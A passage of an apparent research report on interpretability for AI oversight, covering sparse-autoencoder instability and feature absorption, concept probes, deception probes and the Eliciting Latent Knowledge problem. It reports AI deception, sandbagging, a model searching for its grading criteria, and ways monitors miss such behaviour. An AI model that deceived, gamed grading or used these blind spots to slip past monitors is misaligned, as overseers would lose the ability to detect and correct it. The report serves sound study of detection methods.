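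Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are compounds, but the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the feature directions.

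*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less visible problem, in which a specific feature absorbs a more general one. The researchers studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using a concept with a known answer, the first letter of a word. One feature appeared to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but on "short" a feature for that particular word was active instead. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature for "short", that feature no longer had much effect on the model's spelling of the word.

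The training objective rewards this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", with s and t at right angles and each present at strength 1. The activation for "short" is then s + t. An SAE with features s and t rebuilds it perfectly, with a sparsity penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. If t is replaced with a feature that points along s + t, that feature alone rebuilds the activation perfectly at strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Nothing changes for other words that start with S. The SAE therefore gets a lower penalty by switching off "starts with S" whenever the word is "short".

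Absorption can happen whenever one concept always implies another. Suppose a dictionary has a feature labelled "deception" and another for faking test results. The deception feature could fail to activate whenever the model fakes test results, and a monitor that watched only that feature would miss those cases. Checking the texts on which the deception feature is most active would not reveal the problem, because those texts would all be examples of deception. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and it became more common as dictionaries grew larger and sparser.

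A general feature can also replace specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this saves an SAE money, so to speak, under a penalty of λ for each active feature. They treated a concept such as "apple" as a shared fruit direction plus a part of its own with length α. If k fruits are active at once, a dictionary with a feature for each fruit makes no error and costs λk. A dictionary with only a "fruit" feature costs λ for that feature plus α²k for the lost detail. The general feature is cheaper when

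λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.5, it becomes the lower-loss option at λ = 1 when two fruits are active and at about 0.67 when four are. So the researcher's choice of λ helps determine whether the vocabulary distinguishes apples from pears, even if the researcher never considered that distinction. The formula predicted the switch to within 6 per cent in artificial data. In SAEs for Pythia 160M, Zhang and colleagues found the expected pattern across whole families of concepts but could not link it to individual features.

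Sparsity affects errors and stability too. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, SAEs with few active features tended to have letter features that were rarely wrong but missed many words, while the letter features in SAEs with many active features missed fewer words but were wrong more often. For *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia 70M. The share of the dictionary that reappeared in every run was 64 per cent with 64 active features, 56 per cent with 128, and about 3 per cent with 256. Most features in the SAEs with 256 were almost never active, but only about 16 per cent of the rest were stable. A strict limit on active features leaves fewer ways to rebuild the same activation, which probably explains part of the difference.

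The choice of layer has a less regular effect. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features generally became more stable in later layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2, but some Pythia models did not follow the pattern. Training text also matters. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Cho and colleagues got more consistent features by training SAEs on text the model wrote itself. They reasoned that outside text can contain material unlike anything the model knows.

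### Each design expects concepts of a certain shape

Different SAEs use different rules for deciding when a feature is active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each rule works only for concepts arranged in a particular way.

In the traditional ReLU design, a feature's value is w·h + b, or zero if that sum is negative, so the feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, a later design with an adjustable threshold, also has flat boundaries. A feature in either design can isolate a concept only if a single flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose a model represents mild, moderate and severe danger at positions 1, 2 and 3 along one line. A feature can be active only for "mild" or only for "severe", but any feature that is active for "moderate" is also active for at least one of its neighbours.

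TopK keeps only the K largest values, so whether one feature is active depends on the values of the others. Each feature is therefore active in a wedge of directions, which lets TopK separate some concepts that a flat cut cannot. But TopK uses the same number of features for every activation. Some concepts, such as whether a statement is true, may need only one dimension, while researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which needs two. A fixed K will be too large for some concepts or too small for others.

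Hindupur and colleagues confirmed these predictions with artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU features could not isolate a cluster that no flat cut separated from the others, and TopK made large errors on clusters with more dimensions than K. They found similar weaknesses in a small model trained on formal languages and in an image model. They then built SpaDE, an SAE that measures how far an activation lies from a set of learned reference points and can vary the number of active features. It recovered concepts the other designs had missed. In a companion post, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), they write that they do not expect any one design to be best for everything. Their language experiments used artificial grammars, so the results do not show how many important concepts a standard SAE misses in a large chatbot.

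Even designs that rebuild activations about equally well can differ in stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in each dictionary:

| Design | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
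| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several sparsity levels. ReLU gives the most repeatable vocabulary in the table but leaves the most activity unexplained. Someone who chooses ReLU for its stability also gets its flat boundaries and the same blind spots in every run.

Other researchers cluster activations directly, which is closer to what pheneticists did. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, compared hierarchical clustering, K-Means and their own method. Hierarchical clustering, the family of methods that includes average linkage, took 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens and ran out of capacity somewhere above 200,000. K-Means assigns every activation to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, and their own method learns a set of reference vectors.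 To test the groups, they removed a group's direction from an activation and measured how much the model's confidence changed. No method did best on every model and data set, and both faster methods were sensitive to their starting points.

David Hull objected that phenetics already contained theory, and Hindupur and colleagues make much the same objection to SAEs in mathematical form. They relate it to earlier results in machine learning, according to which a method can separate the factors behind a set of data only if its assumptions fit the data. They do not mention taxonomy, so the comparison with phenetics is this report's own. SAEs are also less repeatable than phenetic methods. A pheneticist who applied the same coefficient and clustering rule to the same matrix could expect the same tree, whereas an SAE's categories depend on chance as well as on its assumptions.

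### How well do partly random dictionaries do?

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and how sensible its features look. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested whether SAEs that score well on these measures have found the right features.

They began with artificial activations, for which they knew the true directions. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 features and the correct sparsity. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, one of those three, found three of the 3,200 but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

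Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real models. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. This is a bad sign for oversight, because an SAE's training text may contain few examples of a model deceiving its developers. Stability and accuracy are also separate matters, since TopK found the most true directions here but is among the least repeatable designs on GPT-2.

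The test works much like tests that use the Caminalcules, imaginary animals with a known family tree, though Korznikov and colleagues do not make that comparison. It has the same weakness, because the invented activations may not resemble real ones. In particular, the artificial concepts occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. They fixed the rebuilding directions at random values in one version and the detecting directions in another. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, the rebuilding directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

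The handicapped SAEs scored surprisingly close to fully trained ones. Labels for features in a soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 for accuracy, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. In a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept such as sentiment or programming language, the handicapped SAEs scored 0.69 and the trained ones 0.72, where guessing would give 0.50. A third test involved changing one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The handicapped SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72.

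The soft-frozen SAEs produced many of the best results, but they are not very random, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Training clearly helps, because with completely fixed rebuilding directions, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the fact-editing score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. But a dictionary of more than 70,000 directions will contain some that line up with familiar concepts by luck, and such features get nearly full marks on the usual tests. Korznikov and colleagues therefore present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on SAEs.

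Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Many of the features still got labels that scored well, but few features reappeared from one seed to another, unlike in the trained GPT-2. This suggests that agreement between runs is a better test than label scores, since it revealed a failure that the scores missed.

### Repairs

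Some of these problems come from particular training objectives, and researchers have found ways to reduce them. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduces a design that divides the dictionary into nested groups of features, from a small first group up to the whole dictionary. Each group must reconstruct the activation on its own, and training minimizes the sum of their errors. The first group must do this with only a few features, so those features become general. A specific feature added later cannot take over part of what they represent without making the early reconstructions worse.

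In a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the female feature was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature. Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced this effect, called absorption, on Gemma 2 2B, but they reconstructed the model's activations slightly less accurately.

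The Matryoshka design also made another problem worse. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that when a group has too few features, general features start to include pieces of the specific concepts that accompany them. The small early groups in a Matryoshka SAE are especially prone to this, and giving them less weight in training produced a better compromise on several tests. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that the design does not guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

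A more direct remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But the training also made some features less repeatable, which suggests that less stable directions also help describe the activations. Keeping only recurring features also discards the occasional clear but unusual one, such as Paulo and Belrose's feature for court citations.

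Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict a feature's stability from a single run, using six simple measurements such as how often and how strongly the feature is active. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their predictor ranked the stable one higher about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when it used frequency alone. The best single measurement was how closely a feature's ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary resembled it. Features with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. The predictor worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, and somewhat less well on GPT-2 after they rescaled the measurements. An overseer could use a similar predictor to mark features that are probably accidents of one run, though all the models in the study were small.

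### Does a useful vocabulary have to be unique?

Features can fail to match even when two SAEs have found the same thing. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has features along

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

The second set also consists of three directions at right angles and covers the same space. But the highest cosine similarity between any feature in one set and any feature in the other is 2/3, or about 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs share no features.

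In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features rarely reappeared from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. In an artificial example, SAEs reliably recovered 80 features that pointed in unrelated directions. Another 20 features all lay in one plane, and the SAEs found the plane but divided it differently each time. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way. They also cite a 2026 paper by Bhalla and colleagues, which argues that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of SAE features, so we should expect different seeds to disagree.

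If so, overseers might do better to monitor regions of activation space than single features. A region would be the same in every run but harder to name, because it might hold several related ideas and people would have to decide how to divide it.

Many researchers have stopped looking for one correct dictionary. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether a uniquely correct dictionary exists. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when it is retrained with a different seed, although broader groups of related features may be more consistent. It recommends reporting stability along with reconstruction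 error.

A vocabulary that changes from seed to seed can still be good enough for some kinds of oversight. The "strategic manipulation" feature led Anthropic's staff to a transcript in which Mythos Preview searched for its grading criteria, and they could read it to see what the model had done. A different feature from another seed would have worked just as well if it had led them to the same transcript.

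The absence of an active feature is harder to interpret. Paulo and Belrose recall an early hope that researchers might list all of a model's features and use the list to check that it would never lie. That check requires a complete vocabulary without hidden gaps, and SAEs do not provide one. If no deception feature is active, the model may be honest, but the dictionary may also lack the relevant feature, or a more specific feature may have absorbed it.

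Chance differences between dictionaries also complicate comparisons over time. If two SAEs for the same model can differ in more than half of their features, a new category in next year's dictionary is weak evidence that next year's model has a new concept. Before treating the category as a change in the model, overseers would need to train several SAEs on each model and measure how much the dictionaries differ by chance.

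## What does a list of concepts chosen in advance see, and what does it miss?

Fixing the vocabulary in advance avoids part of this trouble with comparing models. Each concept's definition and example texts stay the same for every model, so a new category cannot appear by chance. The quality of the monitor then depends on how well people have defined the concept and chosen the texts.

### From a definition to a monitor

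*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) documents each step of building probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each concept, the researchers started with a draft definition and some examples from a language model. Each researcher labelled the examples alone, using the draft and their own intuition, and the group then added any criteria they had used that the draft left out. They reached a final definition after two or three rounds. For example, they defined envy as resentment at another person's perceived advantage, which the envious person lacks and wants.

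A probe will use any difference between its positive and negative examples to tell them apart, so ideally the two differ only in the concept. The researchers took short passages from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new passages for each, keeping its sentence structure but including the concept in only one. For ambition, GPT-4o used a template that began "I want the girls to understand this" to write "I aim to reach a million followers this year" with the concept and "I need the followers to see this" without it. The researchers varied the setting, from sport to politics, and threw out pairs that named the concept or used a close synonym.

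GPT-4o did not always write what the researchers asked for, so they used a separate prompt to relabel every passage. They refined this prompt until its labels agreed with human labels more than 90 per cent of the time, and kept only pairs whose passages received opposite labels. This left between 8,000 and 15,000 examples per concept. Human annotators did not always agree with each other. Four who judged ambition and envy reached a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

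In the middle and final layers of Llama 3 8B, the ambition probe was right on about 91 per cent of the examples held back for testing. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, as it should if the probe depends on a real link between activations and labels. When they cut the probe from 4,096 weights to 80, it was still right at least 80 per cent of the time. They also ran the probes on 50 stories of 32 sentences each, with only two sentences per story implying the concept. On average, the ambition score rose above the threshold in those two sentences and fell again afterwards.

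One result suggests that the pairs were less well matched than they look. A probe for ambition was already 87 per cent accurate using only the average of the words' representations from before the model had processed them in context. Word choice must therefore have revealed much of the label, and "aim" in the example above may be one such clue. But a probe that used only the last word's representation scored about 50 per cent at that stage and about 90 per cent in later layers, so the model must have carried information about the passage forward to that word. The test passages came from the same generator as the training passages, and the probes may do worse on text from other sources.

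Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, need less work by hand. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the researcher supplies only a description of a character trait, and an automatic procedure collects activations with and without it. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean of h with the trait − mean of h without it

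The dot product v·h then measures how far a new activation h points in the trait's direction. Adding v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Other researchers have since used the procedure to make ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality scales. The procedure is convenient because it is automatic, but it can also run without anyone reading the examples that define the trait.

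### The case for fixing the definition

Anyone can read the definition of envy and the 15,350 examples behind it, and dispute any of them. Investigators can also use the labels to count errors. If a deception probe misses a lie, they can check whether the definition covers it, which tells them whether the probe failed or the people who wrote the definition are responsible for leaving that lie out.

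Abdelwahab and colleagues object to SAEs partly because people cannot choose an SAE's concepts in advance, and partly because each SAE needs more than a billion training examples. In contrast, people make a concept dataset once and can then use it, with little compute, to train a probe on any model. Abdelwahab and colleagues tested their dataset on seven models from three families and got similar results.

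In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) drew up a much longer list of 175 categories, including animals, emotions and code constructs, to compare four models. They chose 50 typical words for each category and recorded which entries of the activation tended to be positive or negative for those words. In all four models, these patterns separated a category's words from the rest of the vocabulary with an AUC above 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a random example from the category scores higher than a random example from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) In running text, the average AUC was between 0.82 and 0.96. This is good evidence that one list can serve several models, though animal names are much easier to detect than deception.

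Eighteenth-century botanists had a very successful fixed vocabulary. In 1735 Carl Linnaeus divided plants into 24 classes by the number and arrangement of their stamens, the male parts of the flower, and subdivided the classes mainly by the pistils, the female parts. *Methodus Plantarum Sexualis*, Uppsala University's guide to a garden still arranged this way, calls the system simple and practical. A traveller could find an unfamiliar flower's class by counting its stamens, without knowing which plants it was related to.

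The system also split up close relatives. Sage and thyme both belong to the mint family, but Linnaeus put them in different classes because sage has two stamens and thyme has four. Sage ended up in the same class as black pepper. According to Stockholm University's guide to its botanical garden, Linnaeus knew that the system did not reflect relationships. He worked on a separate list of natural groups but arranged his best-known books by the artificial classes. Botanists have now described about 250,000 species of flowering plants, many of them unknown in Linnaeus's time, and sort them into 453 families by descent (Bremer 2007). His key would give nearly all of these plants a class, including species he had never seen, but botanists could infer little else about a plant from its class.

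Neither guide mentions AI, so the comparison with probes goes beyond what they say. The two cases also differ in how consistently people can apply the categories. Two botanists with the same flower will nearly always agree on the number of stamens, but four annotators with the same definition of envy often disagreed. A list of psychological concepts may therefore group unlike things together, as Linnaeus did, and also be harder to apply.

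### Readable from the activations, but is it used?

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but the model may not use that information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to probes in general. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by removing what the probe found and checking whether the model behaves differently. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021, calling it "amnesic probing", and found that a probe's accuracy need not match how important the information is for the task.

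In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested a case with a known answer by training tiny models to close brackets in the right order. In the string ([{}]), the depth, or number of brackets still open, runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true values at 0.67, but removing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the attention link from each closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. The model may still use depth, since other experiments suggested that it helps form those links.

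Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B after instructing the model to answer factual questions wrongly. They used an SAE to break the probe into parts. Since an SAE rewrites h approximately as a sum of feature values z times directions d, the probe's score is roughly

w·h ≈ z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + …

A feature with a large w·d can therefore move the score a lot. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by w·d and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top 100 in the two rankings shared only 12 features.

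Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 per cent of statements, and deleting 54 changed it for 27 per cent. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 per cent of answers, and deleting random features changed 1 per cent. The difference was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where deleting shared features changed 12 per cent of answers and deleting probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent. Part of the mismatch arises because a feature with a large w·d adds nothing to the score while its z is zero. When the researchers also considered how active each feature was, deleting the 16 they selected changed 17.6 per cent of answers.

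The best direction for detecting something can be a poor one for controlling it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a probe perfectly separated invented names from real ones, but pushing the activations along its direction made the model invent more facts about the invented names. A different direction made the model decline to answer, though it was a weak detector. Turning the probe's direction 15 degrees towards this second direction raised refusals from 13 to 60 per cent in one test.

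Low probe accuracy doesn't prove that a concept is absent either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Swapping certain middle-layer activations changed the count, although probes could read little about the count from those activations.

A trace of deception that the model doesn't use would still be a useful warning if it always accompanied deception. But such a by-product can disappear while the behaviour continues, and an overseer who wants to explain or correct the behaviour needs to know which directions produce it.

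### One word, several internal states

Researchers have tested probes most thoroughly on deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, gave it the same factual statements in both cases, and trained a probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe reached an AUC above 0.96 on scenarios about concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), although it sometimes flagged honest answers.

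Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten collections of deceptive and honest answers. They also wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffs, white lies and concealment, and trained a probe for each. Some of the results were:

| Test | General probe (AUC) | Best specific probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Lying in a game, as instructed | 0.984 | 0.985 |
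| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Standing by an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

An AUC of 0.374 means the general probe did worse than guessing, tending to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. A probe for overt lies classed the same answer as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may respond to departures from what the role requires, and in this case telling the truth was a departure.

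The average AUC was 0.689 for the general probe, 0.721 for the best single replacement, and 0.797 when the best specific probe was chosen for each test. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. When they chose a probe on half of a test set, it came first on the other half 45 per cent of the time, against about 6 per cent by chance. Probes trained on examples from each test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten tests. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the answers, though such probes can also pick up quirks of a particular test.

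"Deception" was too broad a category for this model, but some of the 16 narrower ones were too fine. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, so choosing 16 concepts in advance did not produce 16 separate measurements. Only the counterfeiting probe's scores clearly differed from those of all the others.

If a deployed model deceived, it would do so without being instructed to, so it matters a great deal whether a probe is trained on instructed or spontaneous deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, far above the 0.01 expected by chance. A probe trained on instructed deception was 89 per cent accurate on spontaneous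 cases, close to the 93 per cent of a probe trained on spontaneous cases. But when it also had to name the kind of deception, the probe trained on instructed cases recognised only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous cases and tested on instructed ones did much better, with at least 92 per cent accuracy for each kind. The study covers a single model, and another language model judged which spontaneous answers were deceptive.

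Good transfer between subjects can also mislead. In *Rift* (2026), a lie probe trained on one of three subjects, such as history, scored a perfect AUC on the other two. All the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have detected the template rather than the lying.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of cases on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (by definition, by experience, by logic, in fiction and in ethics) generally worked on the other four. They did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its answer to agree with the user. They also failed when the user had asked for false statements, a case in which the researchers counted true statements as lies. That label is debatable, and changing it would change the probes' measured errors. A probe trained on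 all the cases together did well on every one, so the model does have a general direction for truth, which researchers had missed by training on too narrow a set.

They could predict these failures from the directions of the probes, but ordinary cosine similarity was a poor guide because it counts entries of the activation that hardly vary. For probes a and b they used

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ records how much the activations vary in each direction. Suppose a = (1, 2) and b = (1, −2), and the second entry is the same for every text. The ordinary cosine is −0.6, so the probes look nearly opposed. The weighted version ignores the constant entry and gives 1, which is right, because the two probes rank all texts identically. Across pairs of tests, the weighted measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary one.

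Chat training seems to have made the model represent sycophantic lies less like other lies. Factual probes reached an AUC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Training can therefore change which internal states a human word like "lie" covers.

### What nobody listed

Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build a probe for each. This should catch more of the expected cases, but it doesn't help with unexpected ones. Ying and colleagues warn that even a probe with very varied training may miss new kinds of deception.

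A set of probes also doesn't show how much it leaves out. If a change v in the activation is at right angles to a probe's arrow w, then w·v = 0 and the score stays the same. The activations in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries, so with probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, an activation can change in 4,092 independent directions without affecting any of the four scores. Many of those directions may be unimportant, but the probes don't show which. An SAE at least has a residual to measure. Linnaeus also had a class for leftovers, his 24th, which held ferns, mosses, algae and fungi because they have no stamens to count.

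Adding probes only partly helps. When Nalagatla and colleagues ran a version of their method without the list of 175 categories, they found between 37,000 and 682,000 groups of related words per model and layer. The total depends on how readily the method merges similar groups, and an overseer would have no interest in most of them, but nobody could write a list that long by hand.

### Do psychological words fit a language model?

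Ambition, envy and deception are words for human states. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they argue that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a detector for it.

They borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by how it looks, and an opossum plays dead by reflex. A dog that whines at the door may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum than to the poker player, yet a researcher could easily label both its answers and a calculated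 lie as "deception".

Role-play makes the labels even harder to assign. In a test from MASK, a set of scenarios that pressure models to lie, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who assures the president that some documents are safe. Its reply included stage directions about the agent's posture and voice, which suggests it was writing fiction. When asked who might send prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make the model say otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case calling itself Qwen was not a lie.

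Some critics would avoid such words altogether. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warned that a language model basically predicts text, and that "knows" and "believes" can lead people to assume far more. An overseer could follow this advice by monitoring only behaviour, such as whether a model acts differently when it is more obvious that it is being tested. Smith and colleagues consider this a promising practical approach, but it does not address whether the model intends to mislead.

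Their own defence of psychological words follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps to predict its behaviour. Programmers already treat chatbots this way when they say that one "thinks" they are using the wrong software package and correct the prompt. An observer can usually guess what an animal wants and work out from its actions what it believes, but with a language model both are uncertain, and in a plain conversation its only actions are the words it produces.

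Philosophers who think a belief requires an internal structure that represents it would expect a deceptive model to contain something for a probe to find. Dennett's view leaves this open. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to reveal an attack by another. This description of its play is useful to an opponent, but the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because it runs a fresh search for each move. If deception in a language model were like this, a probe for deception could fail even on a model correctly described as deceptive.

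### When the model uses other categories

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes a more general version of this problem. In its thought experiment, an AI protects a diamond in a vault by predicting what the cameras will show after each possible action. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that they still showed it. The AI's internal state might reflect the theft even though the predicted video looked fine. The overseers therefore train a second program, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

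People supply the correct answers for training, which they can do only in situations they understand. A "direct translator", which reports what the AI's internal state implies about the diamond, would fit these answers as well as a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the screens would say. The two reporters disagree only when the person would be fooled, which is when the overseers need the reporter. A probe trained on human labels has the same weakness.

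The problem becomes harder if the AI's categories differ from people's (ontology mismatch). If it represented only atoms, for example, the reporter would have to identify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. The overseers could try to favour the simplest reporter, but one that translates from very foreign categories might be more complicated than one that imitates a person. Christiano and colleagues did not claim that this mismatch was certain, but they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case.

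John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has argued that such a mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours may be uncommon. His "natural abstraction" hypothesis is that the world makes some categories useful to almost any system that has to predict it, so an AI would probably have a concept close to "diamond". The probes that Ying and colleagues transferred between five kinds of truth give this idea some support. But language models learn from human writing, so they could share our categories for that reason alone.

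Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a direction in a model's activations that represents truth, without using human answers. They searched for one that assigns opposite values to a statement and its negation, as a truth direction must. This avoids copying people's mistakes, but other things are consistent in the same way, including what a particular character in a story would say.

Long and colleagues saw a small version of the two reporters in a 2025 experiment, cited by Ying and colleagues. When they told models to deceive, truth probes followed the answer the model had been told to give rather than the facts. When a model answers honestly and correctly, its answer matches the facts, so labels from such answers cannot show which of the two a probe has learned to follow.

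## Can people read a vocabulary that comes from the model?

An SAE does not learn from human labels, but mistakes can still enter when people or language models name its features.

### How a feature gets its label

Researchers have used language models to name the features of SAEs by adapting a method that OpenAI researchers used in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2. A language model reads the passages that most activate a neuron or feature and proposes a description. Researchers then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict the neuron's or feature's activity on new passages.

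*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) notes a limit of this test that the OpenAI researchers also acknowledged. A label can score well by naming something that tends to accompany what the feature responds to. Suppose the "guilt and shame" feature in Mythos Preview actually tracks apologetic language, and that of 100 test passages, 50 contain both guilt and an apology, 5 contain guilt alone, and 45 contain neither. The label would then correctly predict whether the feature is active on 95 of them. The same label would fail badly on a model that apologises out of politeness every time it cannot open a file.

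Looking only at a feature's strongest examples can also hide what it does at lower values. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 on 20 passages about fraud and 2 on 980 passages about ordinary contracts. A language model given only the top 20 will label it "fraud", although contracts make up 98 per cent of the passages on which it is active and about 91 per cent of its total activity. A fraud alarm set at 5 would be right every time it fired, while one set at 1 would be wrong 49 times out of 50. Labellers can reduce this problem by including passages from every level of activity.

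A language model can nearly always find something that a set of passages has in common, even if they do not belong together. This may be why many labels in Gerasimov and colleagues' study scored well even for a GPT-2 with random weights. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model being studied uses the category.

Labels can also be accurate but too vague to help. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, compared SAE labels with a method that uses no labels. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. To interpret a new activation, a language model looks up the most similar stored ones, reads their passages and guesses the common theme. It builds a direction for that theme, removes it from the activation and searches again with the remainder.

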